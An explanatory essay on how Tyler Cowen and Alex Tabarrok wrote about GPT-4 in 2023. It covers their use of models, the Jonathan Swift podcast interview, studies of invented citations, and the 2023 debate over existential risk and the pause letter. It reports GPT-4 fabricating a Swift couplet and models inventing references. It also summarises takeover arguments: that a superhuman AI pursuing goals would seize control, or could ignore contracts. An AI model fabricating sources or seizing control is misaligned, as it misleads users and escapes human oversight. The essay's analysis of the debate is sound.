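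Cowen says he learns more this way because asking questions keeps him actively involved. But in an experiment described by the writer Cal Newport, people who had used ChatGPT to work on fraction problems did worse once it was taken away than people who had never used it. The researchers found a similar drop on a reading comprehension test. Cowen's method is probably less harmful than having the model supply the answers, because the reader still does the reading and uses the model for background.

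He was less careful about doing his own reading of newspapers. On 19 May 2023 he recommended asking for three prominent stories about Nairobi's economy in that month's Kenyan papers "and then keep on going", and called this "much better than trying to read Kenyan newspapers". In *Legible*, the novelist Arnon Grunberg quotes the prompt and an objection from a reader named Hank, who said he would have to trust the Kenyan sources, the journalists and the editors, and then also the model's ability to put it all together from a small sample. The prompt also depends on a version of GPT-4 that can search the web, since otherwise the model would have had to make up the news from May 2023.

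Cowen still uses a version of the idea. When he asked ChatGPT whether it was safe to walk around near a hotel in São Paulo, he told it to check local media, which he calls a useful tweak for many kinds of requests. He says he now does far fewer web searches because a model is often an efficient replacement. In 2023, he and Tabarrok warned people not to confuse models with web search.

### The Jonathan Swift interview

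On 23 March 2023 Cowen interviewed GPT-4 for his podcast, with the model playing the satirist Jonathan Swift, who died in 1745. He asked his questions in writing, and Robin Currie, a colleague, later read Swift's part aloud. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Jonathan GPT Swift on Jonathan Swift* (2023), Cowen did not repeat prompts to get answers he liked better, but he did cut the words "As Jonathan Swift" from the start of many answers, the summaries from the end of some long ones, and a few exchanges that he found boring. The published version therefore sounds less like a chatbot than GPT-4's original answers did.

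Even so, the performance was impressive for a model released nine days earlier. GPT-4 explained Swift's move from the Whigs to the Tories by his dislike of the war with France, his friendships with leading Tories and his loyalty to the Anglican church. When Cowen brought up the book-writing machine in *Gulliver's Travels*, it answered that Swift had meant the machine as satire, but that computers had made something like it real. At other times it slipped out of character, as when it answered a question about which currency reform Swift favoured with a numbered list of four principles.

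GPT-4's jokes were worse. It produced one about potatoes having eyes and corn having ears, with a claim that the joke was popular in Swift's day. Cowen then asked for a joke that Swift would find funny, and got a couplet beginning "So geese in compass, figures may express", supposedly from Swift's *On Poetry: A Rhapsody*. The couplet is almost certainly invented, because its lines barely make sense and have ten syllables, while Swift wrote the real poem mostly in lines of eight. Cowen included the exchange in his blog post as a sample of the humour.

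Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *My Conversation with Jonathan GPT Swift* that it was "too 'textbook-y' in parts", but that overall he was extremely impressed. The interview shows that GPT-4 could hold a long, coherent conversation about a very famous author. Nobody checked the answers, so it doesn't show how often the model was wrong. Cowen was also an unusually well-prepared interviewer. He said later that the episode was hard to prepare for because "you have to read most of Swift". In Economist Writing Every Day's *GPT showing off on Conversations with Tyler*, the economist Joy Buchanan wrote that the replies seemed nuanced and nothing made her suspicious, but that she didn't know enough Irish history to judge them.

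### Invented references

Buchanan had a reason to be wary, because in January 2023 her blog had reported that ChatGPT cited economics papers that did not exist. Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, measured how often this happened. They wrote prompts, ranging from general to narrow, for every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s classification of economics, and counted how many of the cited works were real. Over 30% of GPT-3.5's citations were fake. When they ran the same prompts through GPT-4 several months later, over 20% of its citations were still fake, including 43% of those for the narrowest prompts.

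This is what one would expect from a system that composes text instead of looking it up. A reference has a predictable form (a surname, a year, a plausible title, a journal), so a model can write a convincing one for a paper that doesn't exist. Its training data contains few papers on a narrow topic, so more of the references it gives there are made up. GPT-4's general summaries were competent, which helps explain why Cowen, who mostly wanted context, was much happier with it than someone checking footnotes.

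Buchanan expected a quick fix because such errors are easy to catch. But in April 2025 her team gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, a later model, with web search enabled. Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025) reports that at least a third of GPT-4o's references were not real. The model also cited sites like Investopedia when the prompt asked for published papers. Non-existent citations have since reached the research literature, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied them on a large scale in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. According to their abstract, quoted in Dispatches from Turtle Island (2026), preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of them.

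Cowen answers that hallucinations matter less to someone who asks questions than to someone who has to supply answers. He told Perell that anything you plan to use needs checking, whether it comes from an AI or from Einstein, and that his research assistant checks every claim in his books and is told to act as if "out to destroy me". He also said that the best reasoning models hallucinated less than a tenth as much as models had a year earlier. He gave no data, but Buchanan's 2025 result doesn't refute him, because it concerns GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model. For references, he preferred Perplexity, an AI search engine that shows its sources. "Google is for links, AI is for learning, Perplexity is for references", he told the online magazine Every.

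### Writing and teaching

Cowen does not let AI write for him, and says he wouldn't even if it wrote better than he does. He wants to sound like "Tyler Cowen, this weirdo". But he asks it for background on the law, and he once asked what in a draft some readers might find obnoxious. It pointed to a passage that he agreed was condescending, and he changed it.

He has the opposite rule for students. He had one class of law students write one of their three papers with GPT, and later put GPT-4 on the reading list for his course on the history of economic thought, with a compulsory $20 monthly subscription. By 2026 he was making students write with AI and grading the joint work to a higher standard. He was also teaching them to write alone, because writing teaches them to think. That part of the course would be hard to drop, since he and Roberts, the host of EconTalk, both say they need to write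 in order to think.

Tabarrok was more interested in AI as a tutor. In an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, he quoted a 2014 paper in which he and Cowen imagined a "super-textbook" on a tablet, with AI steering each student to the lectures and exercises they needed. He paired it with a *Washington Post* report on Khanmigo, a tutor that the education charity Khan Academy had built on GPT-4 and was testing at two private schools in California. Khanmigo was supposed to guide students through a maths problem without solving it for them. The 2014 prediction was a good one, but Cowen now doubts that many such specialised tutors will succeed, because he expects students to stick with the ordinary models they are used to.

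### White-collar work in a year

In Marginal Revolution's *Chat Law Goes Global* (2023), Tabarrok based his one-year forecast for white-collar work partly on his own success in using GPTs for writing and research. His account is reliable evidence of what the tools did for him, but most office workers have less freedom than a professor, who chooses many of his own tasks, can spot a bad answer in his field, and needs nobody's permission to change how he works. Even PwC's deal with Harvey, which prompted the post, was an initial 12-month contract, so the firm would only just have finished its trial when Tabarrok's year was up.

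In the customer-support study that the blog posted in April, agents with the AI assistant were 14 percent more productive, so about 88 of them could do the work of 100 without it. Customers were also happier and asked for a manager less often, and agents were less likely to quit. These are big gains from a single tool, but the agents were still doing the same job. The study suggests that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents to newer ones, which would explain why novices gained the most. If the same is true in law, junior staff would gain much more than partners.

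Tabarrok's deadline passed in March 2024, and people were still making his prediction long afterwards. TaxProf Blog quotes the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who expected automation to put millions of white-collar workers out of work in the "next 12 – 18 months". On EconTalk in February 2026, Cowen described white-collar displacement as still to come. He expected no mass unemployment, but thought upper-middle-class professionals might lose the most, and that consulting firms could manage with a third of their current staff.

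Tabarrok seems to have underestimated how long organisations take to change. A guest on a Lawfare podcast about AI and the legal profession argued that AI's effects depend on changes in laws, norms and business models as well as on the latest model's performance. Cowen similarly says in Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once* that adoption may be a bigger bottleneck than intelligence. Some of the change may also be hard to see. Cowen told EconTalk that workers already finish tasks faster with AI and take the saved time as leisure without telling their bosses.

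## How the blog's tone on AI progress changed by May 2023

Tabarrok expected white-collar work to change within a year, while Cowen was thinking about AI on the scale of centuries. Much of what Cowen wrote that spring was about existential risk, the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently wreck civilisation.

He was sceptical of that fear before GPT-4 came out. In a December 2022 talk at the University of St Andrews, which the blog New Savanna (2023) quotes, he described it as the worry that AI "may pulp us into paperclips". He found it an interesting question why effective altruism, a charity movement, had come to combine this worry with fighting malaria. In a Marginal Revolution post three or four days after the launch, he shared Steven Pinker's attack on the same fear and added, "He is harsh, but my view is not far from his."

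Pinker complained that people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another until they are no longer reasoning from experience. The arithmetic supports him if the argument needs every step, since nine independent steps, each 80% likely, give a conclusion that is only about 13% likely (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). But if there are several separate routes to disaster, their probabilities add up.

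### The essay of 27 March

Cowen set out his own view thirteen days after the launch, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). By his standards it is a long post, and he argues the case instead of leaving readers to guess it:

1. Americans have lived through a long period without radical technological change, and that period is ending whatever anyone does.
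2. Nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical new technology.
3. So every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely.
4. AI will bring great benefits, and the United States leads in it.
5. So "we should take the plunge".

Cowen wrote that nearly everyone alive had been living in a bubble "outside of history". In his view, American power had kept Americans physically safe, and technology had not changed radically. He thought AI, "a truly major, transformational technological advance", would bring radical change, and that wars over Ukraine or Taiwan might end Americans' physical safety. He expected the good to outweigh the bad considerably, but thought hardly anyone was prepared. He dismissed almost all the reactions he saw, both optimistic and pessimistic, as "copes".

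The economics blogger Noah Smith liked the post but tweeted the next day that the world had already seen truly radical technological change for over a decade (Smith, 2023). Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection, noting that he had grown up with landline phones and almost no computers. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Smartphones changed how people spend their days, but American productivity grew slowly in the 2010s. Smith's objection mainly weakens the claim that nobody has practice living through upheaval. It does little to weaken Cowen's conclusion, because if the calm ended ten years ago, keeping it is even less of an option.

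### Radical agnosticism

Cowen argues from history that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. No one in Gutenberg's time knew what the printing press would do. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen suggests it contributed to the Wars of Religion. He thinks anyone replaying history would still take the printing press "in a heartbeat", and that people were also right to go ahead with fire.

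These examples can't show that new technologies are safe, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to list it. They are better, though limited, evidence that forecasting is hard. Mowshowitz pointed out that the broad effect of fire was predictable. In the myth of Prometheus, as he learned it, the gods keep fire from humans because they fear humans will use it to displace them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had debated Cowen at a conference of Emergent Ventures, Cowen's grant programme, had a more personal objection. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he recalled that a year earlier Cowen had said that forecasts of AGI made his head hurt, and had treated the question as unanswerable. The forecasters turned out to be right about rapid progress, and many of them, including Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic, were now worried about controlling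 what they were building. Aschenbrenner replied "I've heard that before" to Cowen's claim that nobody could predict the danger either.

This is a strong objection to the claim that *no one* can see ahead, but a weaker reason to believe the builders' fears, because being good at predicting what a model will do doesn't make someone good at predicting how society will respond. Cowen made this argument in May, after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned about AI. In a column in the Star Tribune, Cowen argued that AI experts were not experts on AI's wider effects. He wrote that Hinton's remarks on unemployment "make me downgrade his judgment". He also asked who was an expert in how multiple AI systems would check and balance one another, as human institutions do. The question is fair, but nobody he named could answer it, and it doesn't justify confidence any more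 than it justifies alarm.

Cowen argued that because AI's future was unpredictable, the correct response was radical agnosticism, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He called extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticized this inference in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. In his example, astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, and nobody knows what the aliens want. They might be scientists, missionaries or traders hoping to buy uranium, or they might kill everyone. Listing a hundred possibilities doesn't reduce the chance that they kill everyone to 1%, because there is no reason to assume that all the possibilities are equally likely.

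Alexander also considered whether Cowen was relying on a track record. About a hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counted about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, and Alexander said Cowen had given none. Alexander himself put the risk at 33%.

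Alexander's alternative also depends on how one lists the possible outcomes, which was his complaint about Cowen. He wrote that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Extinction gets 50% if the future is divided into extinction and survival, but 33% if it is divided into extinction, stagnation and prosperity and all three are treated equally.

Cowen replied three days after his essay, in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said he was a big fan of Alexander's but called the post "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote". According to Cowen, Alexander had ignored Hayek, Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on), the argument about China, and the point that AI was coming anyway. Alexander replied, and noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that they were partly arguing about whether he had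 understood Cowen's essay.

Cowen had a point, because he argued that there was no safe alternative and did not simply infer from "we don't know" that "it'll be fine". But Knightian uncertainty doesn't support his claim that extinction is unlikely, because under it nobody can attach a probability to these futures.

Mowshowitz's strongest point was that disaster need not be a specific scenario at all. The chance of catastrophe is a sum:

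P(catastrophe) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Each p is the probability of one particular future that ends in catastrophe. If there are 200 possible futures with a probability of 0.5% each, and 60 of them end in extinction, the risk is 30%, even though each future is unlikely. Mowshowitz thought that most futures with superhuman AI would end in catastrophe, because something smarter and faster than people, which can copy itself and pursues a goal, would tend to take control one way or another. He compared this to predicting, early in the Industrial Revolution, that industrial countries would come to dominate the rest, which someone could have done correctly without knowing which battles they would win.

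This is a reply to Pinker as well as Cowen, because an outcome that could come about in many ways doesn't depend on one long chain of reasoning. The reply does assume that people and institutions will fail to restrain AI systems more capable than themselves, which Cowen doubted. According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz didn't use historical analysis or address China. Mowshowitz had done at least some of both.

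### Taking the plunge

Cowen anticipated the objection that pressing ahead with AI is like boarding a plane with no idea whether it can land safely. He answered that staying on the ground was not an option, because the old stability was ending anyway. For him, the question was whether "we at least get something for our trouble", and he listed cheaper intelligence, help with other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. He saw no hope of an international agreement and no reason to wait for a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI do what people intend.

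This is the best part of the essay because it compares the risk of going ahead with the risk of waiting. A 10% risk from going ahead is a decisive objection if waiting is safe, but a weak one if waiting carries a 9% risk and forgoes the benefits. Cowen gave no figure for either risk, though, and given his agnosticism it is hard to see how he could. His prediction that the good will considerably outweigh the bad is also about the long run.

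Mowshowitz answered that if everyone must board some plane eventually, people should first work on making planes safer. He thought the China argument made a dangerous race more likely and didn't make the technology less dangerous. Aschenbrenner agreed with Cowen that the United States had to stay ahead of China and that AI would not stop. He put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 5% over 20 years. But he rejected the choice between standing still and plunging ahead. He wanted a very large alignment research effort and independent auditors to test powerful models before release.

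Cowen was less opposed to this than his rhetoric suggests. He supported "constructive work" on alignment in the essay, and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures. On the day he attacked Alexander, he also linked to Aschenbrenner's writing on alignment and praised it. He and Aschenbrenner differed mainly over urgency. Aschenbrenner considered alignment an unsolved problem of national importance. Cowen, who ended his essay with "See you all on the other side," treated it as the kind of improvement every technology needs.

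### The pause letter

Two days after the essay, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, began to circulate. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months (quoted in Stein-Perlman, 2023, *FLI open letter*).

Cowen's posts became angrier. In the same list as his reply to Alexander, he called the signers intellectually limited and compared their arrogance to that of public health authorities during the pandemic. He asked where the clergy, politicians and historians were among the signers. At least one historian had signed, as *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) lists Yuval Noah Harari among the best-known signers. Cowen also attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, for proposing airstrikes on "rogue data centers", and asked whether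 that would include those in Beijing and Tel Aviv. Mowshowitz wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Cowen "wasted no time amplifying every voice available in the opposing camp".

Cowen (2023) made his formal case against the letter on 3 April in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*. He argued that a slowdown would politicise AI and harm national security, and might drive talented people out of American companies. Even a voluntary pause would attract Congress's attention, he wrote, and it might never end because nobody had said what proof would allow work to resume. Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of an AI pause* (2023) excerpts his Bloomberg column, in which he asked what Israel or Japan would do if the United States stopped. He suggested they might build their own models, leaving more countries with the technology. He also joked that with more time to prepare ("say,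 another six months?"), the signers might have made a stronger argument.

Cowen's point about allies and his question about proof are both good. But he also worried about a small company with an experiment "nowhere close to having an effective product". That company could have carried on, because the signers had asked for a halt only to systems stronger than GPT-4. Aschenbrenner, who was much more worried about AI than Cowen, also thought a six-month pause would achieve little, because companies would use it to prepare for a bigger training run.

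### Asking for a model

At about the same time, Cowen responded to a paper in which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that he didn't understand why Hendrycks found his own paper so persuasive. He asked for a formal model in which people choose and spread the AIs that please them and can offer AIs contracts, as employers do.

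Cowen gave no equations for the contracts, but economists have a standard model. An employer who can't observe a worker's effort pays a share b of what the worker produces, plus or minus a fixed sum. With simple assumptions about the cost of effort, the best share is:

b = 1/(1 + rσ²)

Here r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is how much luck affects output. A worker who doesn't mind risk (r = 0) keeps all the output, pays the employer a fixed fee, and does the efficient amount of work. If rσ² = 1, the worker's best share is half the output, and in this model the worker does half as much work. This is why Cowen said risk-neutral AIs might give people an ideal result, whereas risk-averse ones would "shirk too much" but still do a fair amount of work.

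Cowen and Hendrycks disagreed about the model's assumption that the worker keeps to the contract or, at worst, walks away. Hendrycks feared AIs that could ignore the contract. Cowen claimed only that contracts would work "for some while", and did not say what would happen afterwards.

Cowen finished by asking whether he could talk Hendrycks "down to 79% chance of doom". It was reasonable to ask Hendrycks to show how he got his 80% estimate, but Cowen was asking for more rigour than he had supplied a week earlier, when he had used no model at all. It is also unclear how a model could have persuaded Cowen, who believes that nobody can foresee these futures.

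In late April Cowen wrote about powerful AI in a different tone. In the Marginal Revolution post "AGI and the division of powers within government", he set aside "the more dramatic scenarios" and asked who in government would get to use a very capable AI if access were expensive or restricted. He asked whether members of Congress could consult it and gain an advantage over challengers, whether a president could keep it from a rival candidate, and whether a British opposition party would have equal access. He also wondered if the system would amount to a fourth branch of government. The post is almost entirely questions, none of which he answered, but he was now taking a specific scenario seriously enough to work through its consequences, something he had discouraged when the scenario was extinction.

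In his May column on Hinton, which Jewish World Review dates to the 10th, Cowen was calmer than in his March essay and more candid about the basis for his optimism. His stated priors were that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that the world has survived technological upheavals before, that countries will always be rivals, and that intellectuals too easily talk themselves into doom. He said the debate was still "largely about priors" on both sides. He also argued that intelligence is "by no means the dominant factor in social affairs", so even very impressive AIs would probably lack the skills to enslave people. This is hard to reconcile with his March essay, in which he expected cheap intelligence to transform the world. One can hold both views, since curing diseases may be easier than conquering humanity, but he would need to explain why the benefits depend so much more on intelligence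 than the dangers do.

Five days later Russ Roberts interviewed Cowen on EconTalk. By Aschenbrenner's account, another guest had recently convinced Roberts that the danger was real. According to the description of EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power over an uncertain risk. Cowen (2023) reprinted the description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, adding only that Roberts was an excellent host. In November he again called for a stronger case, writing in a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023) that the pessimists lacked the body of peer-reviewed research that supports warnings about climate change.

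### Did GPT-4 cause the change?

Cowen had already dismissed the fear of extinction in January, and that view barely changed, but he came to expect more of AI. In January he thought it would give its users a lasting edge, and by late March he thought it would end an era of history.

The essay can't have been a response to the pause letter, which came out two days later. ChatGPT plug-ins, which OpenAI announced on 23 March, fit the dates better. They let the chatbot search the web, run code and use other companies' services. But Cowen mentioned neither plug-ins nor GPT-4, only "all these new AI developments", so we can't tell from the essay which of them impressed him.

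He has since given the credit to GPT-4. In an interview with Sana, he said he had early access to the model, thought "Okay, it's here" within two or three minutes, and began planning changes to his career that day. This is good evidence that the model affected him, though he was describing it years afterwards. It is weaker evidence that the public release did. He didn't say when he got access, and if it was before his January column, the release may mainly have let him discuss openly what he already believed. He also told Sana that he had more or less predicted the AI revolution in a 2013 book, and that it arrived perhaps five years early.

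The link to GPT-4 is clearer in Tabarrok's posts than in Cowen's essay, which would read much the same if another company had released an equally good model. "Baby AGI is Here" and Tabarrok's posts on medicine and the history of the novel are each based on something GPT-4 had done, so he could not have written them about GPT-3.5. But he too was enthusiastic about AI before the launch, and GPT-4 mostly gave him better evidence.

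After 29 March, Cowen was often responding to the letter's signers, Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and then Hinton. That probably explains his sharper tone better than anything he learned about GPT-4 in those weeks. GPT-4 still contributed indirectly, because the signers had called for a pause on training systems more powerful than it.
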